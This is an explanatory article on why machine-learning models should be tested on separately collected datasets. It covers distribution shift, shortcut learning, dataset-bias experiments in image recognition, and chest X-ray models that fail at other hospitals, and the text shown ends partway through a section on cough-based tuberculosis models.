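# Cross-dataset evaluation as a requirement for reporting AI capability and safety results

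## How models are tested, and what a second dataset adds

Cross-dataset evaluation means training a machine-learning model on one or more datasets and testing it on a separately collected one. Most published results come from a narrower procedure, the same-source test, in which a research team gathers one collection of examples, sets some aside, trains the model on the rest and reports its score on those set aside. The same model can score quite differently on the two tests. Researchers have disagreed about how to respond since 2011, when Torralba and Efros trained object recognisers on one image collection and tested them on others. Some would require results on other datasets in any report of what an AI system can do or how safe it is. Others think the same-source score is usually enough, and a third group would focus instead on testing each system where people will use it.

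### The same-source test

Suppose the task is to find pedestrians in photographs taken from a car. The developers begin with labelled examples, each pairing an input x (the photograph) with a label y (pedestrian or none). They feed some of these, the training set, to an optimisation procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. A large enough model can achieve this by memorising the photographs, which doesn't help it find pedestrians in new ones, so the developers count its errors on a held-out test set that they don't use in training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

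The division between training and test photographs is normally random, so both sets follow the same distribution. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label. It determines how common night photographs are, how common pedestrians are, and how often the two occur together. Machine-learning researchers commonly call test data "similar" to training data when both follow the same distribution, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

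Given that, a test score is an estimate in much the same sense as an opinion poll. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the reasoning with two quantities. The empirical error is the average loss over the n test examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model and the loss is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error is the average loss over the whole distribution,

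R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)],

which nobody can compute directly, because nobody has infinitely many photographs. The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error under three conditions. The test data must be independent of the model, so that no test photograph has slipped into training; the test examples must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them.

A score of 95.2% on 1,000 test photographs has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. That margin accounts for chance in the choice of the 1,000, but not for photographs from another city, camera or season, because the expected error is defined only for the distribution from which the 1,000 came. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the step from a score to a claim about the task in general as a further inference with its own conditions. One of these is external validity, which requires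 that scores stay stable when another relevant benchmark replaces the first.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that training data, test data and the data a system meets in operation all share one distribution. Splitting a dataset at random gives the training and test data the same distribution, but it doesn't ensure that operational data shares it, because users' cases are rarely a random sample of the developers' data.

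### How datasets differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is later used on. Statisticians sort shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of a label given the input, p(y | x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In label shift, the frequency of the labels, p(y), changes but p(x | y) does not, as when an epidemic makes a disease ten times as common without altering its symptoms. In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes because people have come to mean something else by the label. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the examples of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which vary over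 time.

Real datasets seldom differ in only one of these ways. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) cites criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too restrictive for common tasks, and works with a shift that combines them. Two hospitals may differ simultaneously in their scanners, in how many of their patients are ill and in what their radiologists label as pneumonia. The difference in labeling makes cross-dataset results hard to interpret, because a model that faithfully reproduces the first hospital's labels will score lower at the second, even though the model may not be at fault.

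Concept shift also limits what anyone can learn without new labels. The same textbook chapter gives the example of a world in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped but the pictures stay the same. Inspecting the pictures could not reveal that the model's right answers have become wrong. Finding that out requires labeled examples from the new source, which a second dataset normally includes.

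A separate collection may not contain unfamiliar cases, though. If two teams download photographs from the same websites in the same year, a cross-dataset evaluation between their datasets may test a model on much the same sorts of people and places it was trained on. An out-of-population test uses people, places or conditions that are absent from the training data or scarce in it. Developers can run one inside a single collection, for instance by keeping every photograph from one city out of the training data. Many tests are both cross-dataset and out-of-population, such as trying a model from one hospital on the patients of another. But evidence for the value of out-of-population tests does not automatically apply to tests on whatever second dataset is available.

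### Shortcuts

Differences between datasets matter partly because models do not always learn the regularities their developers intended. Training favours only right answers on the training set, so a model can learn any feature that produces them. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no stable connection with it elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which pictures show stars always at top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A simple neural network trained on these pictures easily sorts new ones of the same kind. When the shapes move to other corners, its accuracy falls to chance because the rule it learned depended on position. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, the number of white pixels), and testing on pictures from the same distribution cannot show which one the network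 learned.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes two ways shortcuts get into data. Some already exist in the world. Waterbirds mostly do appear in front of water, so a model meant to recognise the bird can rely on the background instead. Others come from how people collected the data, as would happen if every waterbird photograph bore a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph did. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a real example of the second kind, a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used blood from university students for its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. A held-out test set of more patients and students would have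 shown the same high accuracy.

A correlation without a causal basis can still be useful. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that the tidal range predicts how bright the night is, since the moon governs both, and that such a relation may well be stable enough to use. In their reading of the literature, researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on unseen data, no human would use it, or it does social harm. A second dataset directly tests only for failure on unseen data, and it exposes only the shortcuts that it does not share with the first. If both datasets of bird photographs show waterbirds on water, a model that relies on the background will do well on both.

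### Skewed data and missing data

How much a second dataset adds depends on what is wrong with the first. A collection may contain every kind of case in the wrong proportions, or it may lack some kinds altogether. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, write the data as a mixture of domains such as hospitals, cameras or regions:

P = Σ q_d · P_d,

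where P_d is the distribution of cases within domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the whole. In what they call subpopulation shift, every domain in the test also occurs in training, and only the shares differ. In domain generalization the test domains have a share of zero in training.

Arithmetic can often repair a skewed test set. The formula is

target risk = source average of [w(x) · loss(f(x), y)], with w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

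Risk means expected error. The source is the distribution of the available data, and the target is the distribution of interest. Each test example is weighted by how common similar examples are in the target relative to the source. The formula works because averaging over the source multiplies each loss by p_source(x), which cancels the denominator of the weight and leaves p_target(x). Statisticians call this method importance weighting, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. It can be used to train a model, but in *Mandoline*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) use it to evaluate one that has already been trained.

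In an invented example, a model is tested on 1,000 photographs of driving scenes, 900 taken by day and 100 at night. It is right on 98% of the day photographs and 70% of the night ones, so its score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2%. Now suppose that half of the driving happens at night. Each day photograph then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night photograph a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Without any new data, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70 = 84%. If the developers had published the day and night scores next to the total, any reader could have done this calculation with their own proportions.

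Reweighting works only if the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both places and the night photographs in the test set resemble the nights on which people will drive. Under label shift, the ratio of label frequencies, p_target(y) / p_source(y), replaces w(x). This ratio is easier to estimate because there are usually few labels and very many possible photographs. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 night photographs in the thousand, the standard error of the 84% is about 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 for the original score. With only 10, each would carry a weight of 50 and the standard error would be around 7 points. Chen and colleagues describe high-variance weights as a common problem with the method and propose weighting by a few properties that the user believes matter, such as day or night, instead of the raw input.

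The method fails where p_source(x) is zero, because the weight would have to be infinite and there are no examples to apply it to. If the 100 night photographs are removed from the test set, the daytime score of 98% still contributes 49 points, since half of the driving is in daytime. The night half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the data only show that accuracy is between 49% and 99%, and a million more daytime photographs would not narrow that range. If the whole collection lacks night scenes, the training set lacks them too, which is a reason to distrust the upper end. Quoting a single figure therefore requires an assumption about how the model performs at night. That assumption may be sound if similar models have coped, but this test set provides no evidence for it. A second dataset with night photographs would provide some evidence.

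In practice, the boundary between skewed and missing data is blurred. Koh and colleagues mention domains that occur in training but very rarely, as night photographs would if they made up ten of a thousand images. The distinction still matters, because subgroup scores from a same-source test can provide much of the information a second dataset would when a collection only has the wrong proportions, but not when it lacks some kinds of data entirely.

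### Accuracy, average precision and AUC

Whether a model holds up on a second dataset also depends on the measure. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Two other common measures suit models that give each case a score and let the user set the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Average precision is the mean of the precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) at each positive case, going down the ranking from the highest score. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

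Average precision depends on how common the positives are. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two artificial patient groups with the same 100 positives, one with 100 negatives and the other with 1,900. Average precision is 0.918 in the first group and 0.463 in the second, while the AUC stays the same. A random ranking would score about 0.5 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so 0.463 is well above chance. Average precision can therefore differ widely between datasets with different proportions of positives, even when the model distinguishes positives from negatives equally well in both.

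AUC can mislead in the opposite direction, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that five photographs with pedestrians score between 0.6 and 0.9, five without score between 0.1 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. Accuracy is 100% and AUC is 1. A different camera then produces dimmer pictures, and every score halves. The photographs with pedestrians now score between 0.30 and 0.45, and those without between 0.05 and 0.20. The order is the same, so AUC is still 1, and a developer who compared AUCs between the two cameras' datasets would find no drop. But at the 0.5 threshold the system misses every pedestrian, and its accuracy falls to 50%. A threshold of 0.25 would restore accuracy to 100%, but the developers need labelled photographs from the new camera to know that.

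## The 2011 experiments on image collections

Computer vision researchers had already seen scores fall on a second test set before the 2011 experiments. In 2005 the organisers of the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, a competition in recognising motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people in photographs, gave the twelve competing teams two test sets. The first came from a random split of the same standard collections as the training images. The organisers assembled the second from new sources, including Google image search and local photographs, and the teams did worse on it. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment that partly explains why. A classifier that used only the background of each picture could often identify the object in the first test set, where, for example, most of the car pictures showed a street, a car park or a building.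 The backgrounds in the second set were less informative, and the classifier performed close to chance on bicycles.

The organisers also intended the new pictures to be harder, with more clutter and more varied poses, so no one could tell from the lower scores how much the change of source mattered. Separating the effect of source from that of difficulty requires several collections, each used for both training and testing. Torralba and Efros made that comparison in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011).

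### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros started with a game in which people look at three photographs from each of twelve well-known collections and match them to the collections' names. Most people in their labs got more than 75% right. The researchers then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that multiplies each measured feature of an image by a learned weight and adds up the results, to identify which collection an image came from. They trained it on 1,000 images from each collection and tested it on another 300 from each. They tried four sets of features, ranging from 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails to counts of local edge patterns. The best version named the right collection for 39% of the images, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

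If the twelve collections were random samples of the same visual world, no program could reliably beat 8% on new images. They clearly weren't, but their makers had also had different aims. Some wanted whole scenes, others wanted single objects, and COIL-100 consists of household objects on a black background. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on pictures of cars from five collections, cropped to remove most of the surroundings. The program still got 61% right, against 20% for guessing. The Caltech-101 cars were mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, PASCAL's cars appeared from unusual angles, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

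Researchers call this method dataset classification. It requires no manual labelling, because the right answer for each image is the collection it came from. A high score shows that the inputs differ, but not that the difference matters for recognising objects. For example, a program might tell two collections apart by the sharpness of their cameras, even if a car recogniser that ignored sharpness worked equally well on both. The method also cannot detect that two teams used the word "car" differently, because the program isn't given the object labels. Measuring how much the differences affect object recognition requires a cross-dataset evaluation.

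### Six collections, each tested on the others

For this experiment, Torralba and Efros chose six collections in active use that all had labelled cars and people. The two tasks were classification, in which the program ranks whole images by how likely they are to contain the object, and detection, in which it picks out the boxes within images that contain it. Using standard methods of the time, they trained a separate classifier on each collection and ran every classifier on all six test sets.

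The score was average precision, which depends on how common the positives are, so Torralba and Efros gave every classification test 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, and every detection test 10 positives and 20,000 negatives. A random ranking would score about 5% in classification. The following results for car classification are averages over 20 runs.

| Trained on | Caltech-101 | ImageNet | LabelMe | MSRC | PASCAL | SUN09 | Mean of the other five | Drop |
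|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | **96.9** | 33.1 | 31.1 | 42.1 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 26.7 | 73% |
| ImageNet | 52.3 | **57.4** | 29.6 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 11.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| LabelMe | 43.6 | 22.9 | **34.0** | 24.5 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 28% |
| MSRC | 40.3 | 32.6 | 27.0 | **68.4** | 24.9 | 9.3 | 26.8 | 61% |
| PASCAL | 44.2 | 43.9 | 25.5 | 39.4 | **35.2** | 10.1 | 32.6 | 7% |
| SUN09 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 29.5 | 21.9 | 16.3 | **28.2** | 19.8 | 30% |

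Each row gives one classifier's scores on all the test sets, and each column gives all six classifiers' scores on one test set. Bold figures are scores where the training and test images came from the same collection. The classifier trained on MSRC, a collection from Microsoft Research in Cambridge, scored 68.4 on MSRC's own test images. On the other five test sets it averaged 26.8, a drop of 41.6 points, or 61%. On SUN09 it scored 9.3, not far above a random ranking.

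The six car classifiers averaged 53.4 on the datasets they were trained on and 27.5 on the others, a drop of 48%. Torralba and Efros remark that a drop this large would move the top method in the PASCAL competition to near the bottom. Person classification fell from 43.7 to 23.4, or 47%, and person detection from 71.1 to 45.6, or 36%. Car detection fell from 72.4 to 44.8, or 38%, although their table lists this drop as 48%.

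### Why a single drop can mislead

Each row compares scores on tests of very different difficulty. Classifiers trained on Caltech-101 nearly solve its own test, scoring 96.9 on cars and 99.6 on people, and detectors score 100 on both. Ponce and colleagues had already pointed out that most Caltech-101 pictures show one centred object in a standard pose with little clutter. Because Caltech-101's percentage drop is measured from these high scores, it can be large even when a classifier does comparatively well on other collections. In car classification, Caltech-101's drop was 73% and SUN09's was 30%, yet the Caltech-101 classifier averaged 26.7 on the other collections and the SUN09 classifier only 19.8. In car detection, though, Caltech-101 was the poorer training set, with an average of 22.2 on the other collections compared with 51.9 for SUN09.

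Some classifiers scored higher on other datasets than on their own. In person classification, those trained on PASCAL and ImageNet both scored 20.7 on their own tests but averaged 27.1 and 33.9 on the others, so their drops are negative (−31% and −63%), meaning that performance rose. The ImageNet classifier's average was high because of two easy tests, Caltech-101 (76.7) and MSRC (61.0). On SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL it averaged 10.6, about half its score on ImageNet.

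Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem because the test set stays the same. On ImageNet's car images, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, and the five trained on other datasets averaged 29.4. In all six columns of the car table, the classifier trained on the same dataset it was tested on beat the average of the others, by margins from 5.5 points on LabelMe to 57.5 on Caltech-101. The overall averages, 53.4 for classifiers tested on their own dataset and 27.5 for the others, are also a fair comparison because each test set has equal weight in both.

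The overall percentage drop depends partly on the collections where models scored very high when trained and tested on the same collection. Without Caltech-101 and MSRC, both as training sets and as tests, car classification averages 38.7 on the same collection and 22.6 on others, a drop of 42%. Person classification averages 21.0 and 10.6, a drop of 50%. Easy tests therefore distort individual rows but don't produce the overall result. The bigger limits are that the study covered only two kinds of object, used small test sets, printed no margins of error, and relied on methods that predate modern neural networks.

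### Four suspected causes

The size of the losses surprised Torralba and Efros, given that most of the collections drew on the same source, the internet. They suspected four biases:

- Selection bias comes from which pictures a team gathers, such as street scenes, nature scenes or the results of keyword searches.
- Capture bias comes from how people take photographs. The object is usually in the centre, and when they searched Google for "mug", nearly all the mugs had their handles on the right.
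- Label bias arises because categories are vague, so one labeller writes "grass" where another writes "lawn".
- Negative-set bias comes from the examples that a collection offers as "not a car", which stand in for the rest of the world.

Torralba and Efros blamed the image collections as well as the algorithms. If every "car" in a collection is a race car seen from behind, no reasonable method trained on it will recognise a family saloon from the side.

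Torralba and Efros also tested for negative-set bias. They trained detectors on each collection as before and kept the test positives from that collection, but replaced the test negatives with the same number drawn from all six collections combined. For cars, the score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 on SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 on LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 on PASCAL, which means that these detectors misclassified some objects from other collections as cars. Caltech-101's score didn't change, and ImageNet's rose from 60.5 to 65.2. They credit ImageNet's result to its wide variety of negatives and think Caltech-101 was too easy for the change to matter. The average loss was 5.9 points, compared with 27.6 when the whole test set came from other collections, so unfamiliar negatives seem to explain only part of the drop in car detection.

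A collection can also have too few negatives of the right kind. Boats, like waterbirds, nearly always appear with water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the water instead. To prevent that, the negatives must include plenty of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. Torralba and Efros did not test for this problem because doing so would take huge amounts of labelled, unbiased negative data.

### The exchange rate between datasets

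They also expressed the cost of using another collection's data as a price. Write AP(i→j, n) for the average precision on collection j's test of a detector trained on n examples from collection i. The value α of one example from i, measured in examples from j, is the number that satisfies

AP(j→j, n) = AP(i→j, n/α).

On PASCAL's test, one LabelMe training example of a car is worth 0.26 PASCAL examples, so it takes nearly four LabelMe cars to match one PASCAL car. PASCAL had 1,250 cars for training. Average precision grows slowly with more data, and Torralba and Efros assume that a modest gain, perhaps 10 points, would require adding ten times that number. This would take 12,500 more cars from PASCAL or about 48,000 from LabelMe, which they round to 50,000.

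Torralba and Efros found that every exchange rate between different collections was below 1. The rates also depended on direction. A SUN09 car was worth 0.72 PASCAL cars on PASCAL's test, but a PASCAL car was worth 0.29 SUN09 cars on SUN09's. On Caltech-101's test, cars from the other collections were worth nothing. Torralba and Efros conclude that for systems meant for the real world, current datasets are "better than nothing, but not by much". This conclusion goes beyond their data, which compare datasets only with one another. They concede that measuring a dataset against the real visual world would require another dataset, which could be biased too.

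### What Torralba and Efros asked for

In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias," Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros called the near absence of published cross-dataset results the biggest warning sign about the field's datasets. Their main request was that people building new datasets run the same checks early, and they offered to publish the code. They also suggested ways to reduce each bias, such as using several search engines in several countries, flipping images left to right, and using negative examples from other collections. They suggested treating scores on existing benchmarks as a sanity check and a convenient way to compare methods, with less weight on which method came first.

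On their paper's project page, Torralba and Efros complained that researchers made virtually no systematic comparisons across datasets, and they began a list of publications that did report such results. They did not propose that conferences or journals require them. Their talk ended with the appeal "Let's evaluate datasets", according to slides in the University of Washington's computer vision seminar *CSE 590V* (2011). They expected the trend towards larger datasets to ease the problem, but *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) still found a cross-dataset gap among much larger web collections.

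### Trying to remove the bias

If each collection is a distorted sample of one visual world, a model might learn the distortions separately and discard them. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), tried this, with Torralba and Efros among the authors. Their classifier for dataset i uses the weights

wᵢ = w_vw + Δᵢ,

where w_vw is a set of "visual world" weights shared by all datasets and Δᵢ is a correction for dataset i alone. Training minimises

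½‖w_vw‖² + (λ/2) Σ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁ · E_shared + C₂ · E_own.

E_shared is the total penalty for errors the shared weights w_vw make on examples from every dataset, and E_own is the penalty for errors each wᵢ makes on its own dataset. Patterns that hold across all the datasets reduce both penalties, so they tend to go into w_vw, while a pattern specific to one dataset can go into its correction Δᵢ. A large λ keeps the corrections small and pushes the model towards a single set of weights. For a new dataset, the correction is unknown, so the method uses w_vw alone.

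Khosla and colleagues evaluated the method on five kinds of object with leave-one-dataset-out testing. They trained on three of four collections, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each had served as the test set. They compared the method with an ordinary support vector machine trained on the pooled data from the same three collections. The shared weights improved average precision by 2.8 points in classification and 0.7 in detection. These gains are small compared with the losses Torralba and Efros had measured.

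The same study shows that adding data from other collections can make a classifier worse on its own collection. Classifiers for "car" trained only on the collection they were tested on averaged 74.3, while an ordinary classifier trained on all four collections averaged 69.9. Adding each collection's own correction to the shared weights raised the average to 74.2, but this requires knowing which collection a picture comes from.

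Khosla and colleagues also checked whether the corrections captured what distinguished the datasets. They used each correction, Δᵢ, to pick out images of its own collection from a mixed pool, first of cars and then of people. The matching correction ranked those images best in seven of eight cases, although nobody had trained it to do so. They closed the paper by hoping their work would encourage researchers to evaluate algorithms across datasets.

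### Neural features

All of these experiments used features designed by hand. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet did extremely well in a large recognition competition, and researchers soon began using the outputs of such networks' last layers as ready-made features for other tasks. Some work before 2015 seemed to imply that these features had solved dataset bias or soon would. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) tested this on twelve collections, partly different from the original twelve.

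In the dataset-naming test, the neural features made the collections easier to tell apart. Cross-dataset scores depended heavily on the object. A car classifier trained on ETH80, a collection of pictures of toys, and tested on photographs of real objects from another collection, MSRCORID, scored 25.2 with hand-designed features and 90.9 with neural features. A cow classifier with neural features scored 90.1 on ETH80 but 5.3 on MSRCORID. Tommasi and colleagues point out that the 1,000 classes in the network's original training included cars but not cows, and that a cow's shape varies more than a car's. Good transfer for one object may therefore reflect what the earlier training data contained, and it is weak evidence about other objects.

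They also found that negative-set bias remained. When they took the negatives in every cow test from the training collection, so that only the cows were new, the MSRCORID classifier's score on PASCAL rose from 14.1 to 69.4. Its low original score was therefore mostly due to failing to reject unfamiliar objects, rather than failing to recognise PASCAL's cows. The ETH80 classifier improved little and still scored around 10 on each of the other collections, so its problem was recognising the new cows.

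With hand-designed features, the method of Khosla and colleagues usually beat simple pooling of the training collections, but with neural features pooling usually did better. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that the richer features pick up more detail specific to each collection, which leaves less for the shared weights to use. Even the better of the two methods did worse than training on the test collection. For cows in PASCAL, it scored 34.3, compared with 53.7 for a classifier trained on PASCAL.

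Fine-tuning, which continues the network's training on a new collection, mainly improved scores on that collection. After fine-tuning on Caltech-256, the network named the right object in 86.4% of that collection's test images but only 25.7% of SUN's. A classifier using the unmodified network's features had scored 73.2% and 20.2%, though with about an eighth as many training images. Self-labelling did better in a separate test, where it consistently raised scores. In this procedure, a classifier predicts labels for images from the collection it will be tested on, adds its most confident predictions to the training set and trains again. It therefore needs unlabelled images from that collection in advance.

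### Percentage drop as a measure

Tommasi and colleagues objected to the percentage drop itself because it hides the score from which a model falls. A 75% drop takes one model from 100 to 25 and another from 25 to about 6, and those are very different results. In their longer version of the paper, Tommasi and colleagues argue that a model which performs poorly on its own collection gives little basis for conclusions about how it generalises. They proposed a cross-dataset measure,

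CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(home score − mean score elsewhere)/100)),

in which values above 0.5 indicate bias.

The two measures can give opposite results. In a task with 40 kinds of object, a classifier trained on Caltech-256 with hand-designed features scored 25.2% on Caltech-256 itself and averaged 12.2% on ImageNet and SUN. With neural features, it scored 73.2% and 38.1%. The percentage drop fell from 51.5% to 47.9%, which looks like an improvement, but CD rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which counts as more bias. Someone planning to use the classifier on new pictures would prefer 38.1% to 12.2%, but neither measure reports the average accuracy on other datasets.

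CD also has weaknesses. Tommasi and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 1, but its actual range is 0.27 to 0.73 because the two scores can differ by at most 100 points. It also depends only on the difference in points, so a fall from 100 to 75 and a fall from 30 to 5 both give 0.56, even though the first model is still right most of the time and the second rarely is. A reader who has the home score and the score on each other dataset can calculate either measure and also see which tests were easy.

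## The case for requiring cross-dataset results

Torralba and Efros urged researchers to publish cross-dataset results but left the choice to them. The case for making such results compulsory is that shortcuts can otherwise go unnoticed. A same-source test can't reveal a shortcut that holds throughout the collection, and a model's authors have little reason to look for one, because removing it would lower the score they are about to publish. Readers then take "detects pneumonia with an AUC of 0.93" as a claim about pneumonia, when it may only be true of the two hospitals that supplied the X-rays. The mistake can last until someone tries the model elsewhere, possibly on patients. The authors could have caught it sooner and with less effort, since they have the model and know how they prepared the data. On this view, the burden of showing that a score holds up on other data falls on whoever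 publishes it.

The argument holds even if most models don't fail on other datasets, as long as failures are common enough to matter and hard to predict from the same-source score. Much of the evidence on both points comes from medicine and image forensics.

### Pneumonia and hospital identity

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported the AUC of 0.93 in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They used the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images and both sets together to train neural networks to detect pneumonia, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

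The NIH network had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on its own hospital's patients and 0.717 at NIH. In Indiana the two networks scored 0.725 and 0.756, respectively, and neither did significantly worse than at its own hospital. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the margins of error were too wide to rule out a sizeable drop. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

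The 0.931 is odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The explanation lies in how common pneumonia was at each hospital: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had the label and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A program can therefore do well on the combined test by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUC would be

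AUC = (s + t) / 2,

where s is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and t is the share of the remaining images that come from NIH. (Two images from the same hospital tie, and a tie counts as half.) In the full collection s is 0.915 and t is 0.799, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images, although it ignores the lungs altogether.

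Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the hospitals apart, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To find out whether pneumonia detectors also exploit differences between hospitals, they assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network scored higher on new patients from those two hospitals but not on patients in Indiana. A team that chose among these training sets by scores on patients from the same two hospitals would have picked one that rewards recognising the hospital.

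Zech and colleagues did not write an analysis plan in advance, so their original comparisons deserve some caution. The experiment that altered pneumonia rates is stronger evidence because its training sets differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

### Similar scores at home, different scores elsewhere

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, tested every combination of four public X-ray collections: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, matched six labels across the collections (five conditions and "no finding"), and trained seven neural network designs on each collection. The table shows AUCs averaged over the seven designs.

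| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The average score is 0.88 on the collection that supplied the training data and 0.63 on the others. Transfer worked fairly well between ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, but no training set from outside Stanford produced an average above 0.59 on CheXpert. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were labelled with the same software, so differences in labelling software can't explain why models trained on MIMIC-CXR did little better than chance on CheXpert. But the labels in both collections are poor. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each collection and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels.

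Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance depends more on the pair of datasets than on the network design, and the averages support this. Average AUC ranges from 0.51 to 0.82 across the twelve pairs of different datasets, but only from 0.57 to 0.66 across the seven designs when tested on outside data. Individual results can still vary a lot with the design. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, both trained on MIMIC-CXR, scored 0.872 and 0.875 on its own test images but 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest. Nothing in the same-source scores indicated that ResNet101 would do almost as well on PadChest while ResNeXt101 would do no better than guessing. When trained on CheXpert, the same two designs also scored similarly on its own test images (0.816 and 0.831) and very differently on PadChest (0.880 and 0.543).

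Rafferty and Rajan trained each network with a single random seed, so these gaps may reflect chance in one training run rather than the design. The PadChest figures are also noisy because, after filtering, that collection had only 48 images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). That leaves about five for testing, yet the averages give pneumothorax the same weight as every other label. However, even if a gap is due to chance, a hospital that receives the model from the bad run still gets a model that performs poorly on its patients, and it could not tell this from the same-source score.

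The results look worse still when a hospital has to act on a model's output. Rafferty and Rajan set each network's thresholds on the dataset it was trained on and kept them fixed on the others, because they consider recalibration rarely possible in practice. On ChestX-ray14, a ResNet50 trained on that dataset had a sensitivity (the share of positive cases it flags) of 0.808 and a specificity (the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged) of 0.755. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity was 0.999 and its specificity 0.001, so it flagged nearly every patient. (The article's text swaps these two figures, but its table has them in the order that fits the other scores.) The network's AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.664, so it still ranked patients somewhat better than chance, and resetting the thresholds on labelled local images would recover some of the loss.

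Same-source scores can also hide differences between approaches. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared two ways of building models that outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. One adapts DINOv2, a network already trained on 142 million ordinary images, and the other trains a network from scratch. With the full training sets, the adapted model was no more accurate on held-out images from the same source. It was more accurate on all eight test sets of outside images, although one of these sets repeated images from another and two came from the same archive as the training data. Kutlusan and Li describe the shift between hospitals as "invisible in the measurement usually reported". A hospital that compared the two approaches only on same-source images would have no reason to prefer the one that transfers better.

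### Coughs and symptoms

Early studies of tuberculosis screening from cough recordings reported AUCs of about 0.95, almost always on small private collections. In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on three larger public datasets (CODA, TBscreen and one from Zambia) and tested each model on the datasets it had not been trained on. For comparison, they also trained a simpler statistical model, logistic regression, on nine facts about each patient, including age, HIV status, fever and weight loss.

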